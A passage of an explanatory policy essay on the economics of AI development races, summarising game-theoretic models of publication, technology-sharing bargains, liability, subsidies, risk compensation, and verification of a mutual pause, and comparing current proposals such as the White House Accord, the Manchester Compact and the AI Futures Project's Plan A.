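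In practice, publication falls short of this. A company that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes. It may also keep its most valuable findings private, which gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign developers can also read whatever it publishes. In Gan's two-country model, halving the rate at which the leader's discoveries spread would let the leader pause for about three months longer before the follower could catch up. Publication would make discoveries spread faster and so shorten the time available for a pause.

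Even perfect publication would lead companies to account only for the danger to each other, not for the public's losses. A company could also publish its safety test results without revealing how it built its system. This would help others avoid the same mistakes but leave the race for capability unchanged.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leading state can try to persuade a rival to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the rival stops trying to develop the most powerful kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

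In one model, two states can do research in each period. Research may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Eventually one discovery is a breakthrough that gives the winner a large and lasting advantage. The states can instead agree that only the leader does research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

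The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, since only one of them is testing new discoveries.

The bargain can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one example with a very valuable breakthrough, the states cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to try to win. When it is three or more behind, the leader sees little danger of losing and won't share. If losing would do much less harm, the leader refuses at every gap, because it has less to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the states don't cooperate at any gap, because both want the immediate profits from research.

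Paying a laggard to stop racing sometimes fails where sharing technology with it would work. If the leader pays in advance, the laggard can take the money and continue racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the gap grows while the laggard does no research, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will resume racing shortly before the payments stop. The leader can foresee that too and will stop paying earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so they never make a deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race. Payments work in some other cases, particularly when discoveries are slow.

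Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected that they would be giving something up for nothing. The superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved it in June 1968. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

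The negotiations are good evidence that countries wanted something in return for restraint, but how much the technology itself prevented proliferation is less clear. Some countries also had security guarantees from a nuclear power, and some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also came after the superpowers had built the bomb, whereas the laggard in a race for a new technology would have to give up a prize that nobody has won yet.

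This kind of bargain weakens the contest effect but doesn't raise the leader's internalised share, so the leader may still provide too little safety.

### Liability and subsidies

Liability for damage to others raises the share of the damage a developer internalises, but a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $10 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the claims. It therefore counts only a tenth of the damage. Liability doesn't raise the share at all for a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

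A government could instead charge developers before an accident. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier model by The Anh Han and others in which taxes on unsafe development and rewards for safe development can both reduce risk, although taxes may also suppress too much useful innovation. Jensen and colleagues also point out that governments may regulate their own companies too lightly to compete with other countries. Liability between states is also hard to enforce because no court can force a powerful state to pay.

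Other states could pay the developer for extra safety. In the opening example, raising safety from 0.5 to 5 units would cost the developer about 203 and benefit the other states by 405. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. But each of the other states would prefer the rest to pay, so the payment is itself a public good. The paying states would also need to check that the developer spent the money on safety.

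A serious difficulty with subsidies for computing power is that a developer can use it for either safety or performance. Suppose, in the model by Jensen and colleagues, that doubling the computing power devoted to safety or performance improves that one by 41 percent, but every 1 percent gain in performance makes the system 1.5 percent less safe. If a developer doubles its computing power and divides it as before, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16 percent, so cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous. If each 1 percent gain in performance reduced safety by only 0.5 percent, the odds would improve by about 19 percent, and the race would become safer.

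A very large subsidy to a single developer can reduce the chance of disaster to nearly zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, and it can afford a great deal of safety work because the subsidy makes its computing power almost free. A modest subsidy may do harm by intensifying the race. If safety work greatly reduces performance, subsidizing the more productive developer is usually better than subsidizing the weaker one, but giving no subsidy may be best.

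Even subsidizing the developer that fears disaster more can backfire. In some examples, the subsidy leads its reckless rival to cut more corners on safety, and the careful developer can't make up for this. These results come from testing many combinations of assumptions and may not hold under others, but they give good reason to doubt that a government can make a race safer just by funding whichever company seems most responsible.

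### When safer technology encourages risk

Governments and researchers can also try to develop safety measures that slow states down less. But people may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. Unlike the public-good effect, this can happen even if a state bears all of the harm itself.

In the race model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that doesn't wait can use either the most powerful version of a technology it can build or a less powerful version it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

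We calculated the overall risks in the next table from one of their examples, in which enmity is 0.3, the less powerful version always carries a 5 percent risk, and one state starts ahead. When the model has several equilibria, we used the safest one.

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait, but use the less powerful version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
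| 18% | The leader uses the less powerful version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 10% | Both always use the most powerful version | 11% |
| 5% | Both always use the most powerful version | 5% |

Lowering the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent makes a disaster about four times as likely, because both states respond by acting less carefully. The leader becomes less cautious when the risk falls to about 20 percent, and the laggard stops waiting at about 17 percent. Below 17 percent, further improvements make a disaster less likely, since the states are already using the most powerful version and can't become more reckless.

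Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will use a dangerous technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or work on making the less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it over the more powerful one.

The large jumps in this example occur partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. The companies in Gan's model can change their speed gradually. When safety research becomes more productive, they speed up only enough to cancel 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. Risk compensation is probably a stronger argument against small safety improvements to a weapon that states have so far refused to use than against safety research for AI companies that are already racing.

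### Checking that a rival has stopped

Gan also models an agreement in which two countries stop improving AI for 36 months but continue safety research. Either country could overtake the other by secretly improving its AI, so both pay for monitoring.

In Gan's example, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but 1 if the rival does and starts racing again. Monitoring has to catch cheating at least 32 percent of the time to make it unprofitable. Each country will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring, which is what it gains by avoiding a race.

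Monitoring a pause becomes harder the longer it lasts. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project that starts later will catch up faster. It then has to be found sooner, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

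The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement can no longer hold. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheating country to overtake a rival. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries will never agree. A two-month delay in responding to a discovery shortens the agreement to 10.9 months. So does computing power that doubles every three months instead of every six, which suggests that limiting new chips would help a pause last.

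Similar countries have less time to react. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. These two countries could not begin an agreement unless monitoring became much cheaper. Verified safety research can help by making the pause more valuable. If both countries do as much of it as the leader would alone, the agreement in the main example lasts 25.5 months.

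A greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement stronger. In the main example, governments believe that a race carries a 40 percent risk. If they believed the risk was 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let a rival cheat than restart the race. Its threat to respond to cheating would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

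These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. The model also assumes that a country loses a great deal as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after the pause ended. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

The benefit of a pause is uncertain too. A 24-month pause by both countries lowers the global risk from 80 to 7 percent if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower's project also remains dangerous until it finishes, the risk is still 79 percent with the pause.

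### Current proposals

The proposals now under discussion differ in whom they would bind and whether they would limit speed.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, voluntarily | No |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Companies that accept them | Yes, if a company must stop at a limit |
| Britain's planned Manchester Compact | States that join | Not in the plans so far |
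| The AI Futures Project's Plan A | The United States and China | Yes |

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

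The Accord could lead companies to do more or better safety work, but it has no penalties and leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, and uses the 53.6 percent risk at higher safety spending to illustrate how limited the benefit might be. That comparison doesn't measure how well the audits will work. Making the Accord law would oblige companies to keep its promises, but they would still have the same reasons to hurry.

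Limits on capability come closer to a common rule. If every leading company had to stop at the same level until it could show that going further was safe, none would lose ground by waiting. If only OpenAI observed the limit, that would be unilateral restraint, and rivals could overtake the company. Companies would also need a measure of capability that they couldn't easily manipulate, and they might still race each other up to the limit. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

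Plan A would have the United States and China pause AI development at the level of the best human experts from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The plan binds states and limits the speed of development, but it would have to last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example.

Britain wants to negotiate the Manchester Compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Waiting makes sense if strict British rules would mainly benefit other countries.

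Incident reports would also let every country learn from one developer's accident, and independent checks could give governments some of the experience they need to verify a later limit on speed. But the value of these checks depends on the methods they use. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.
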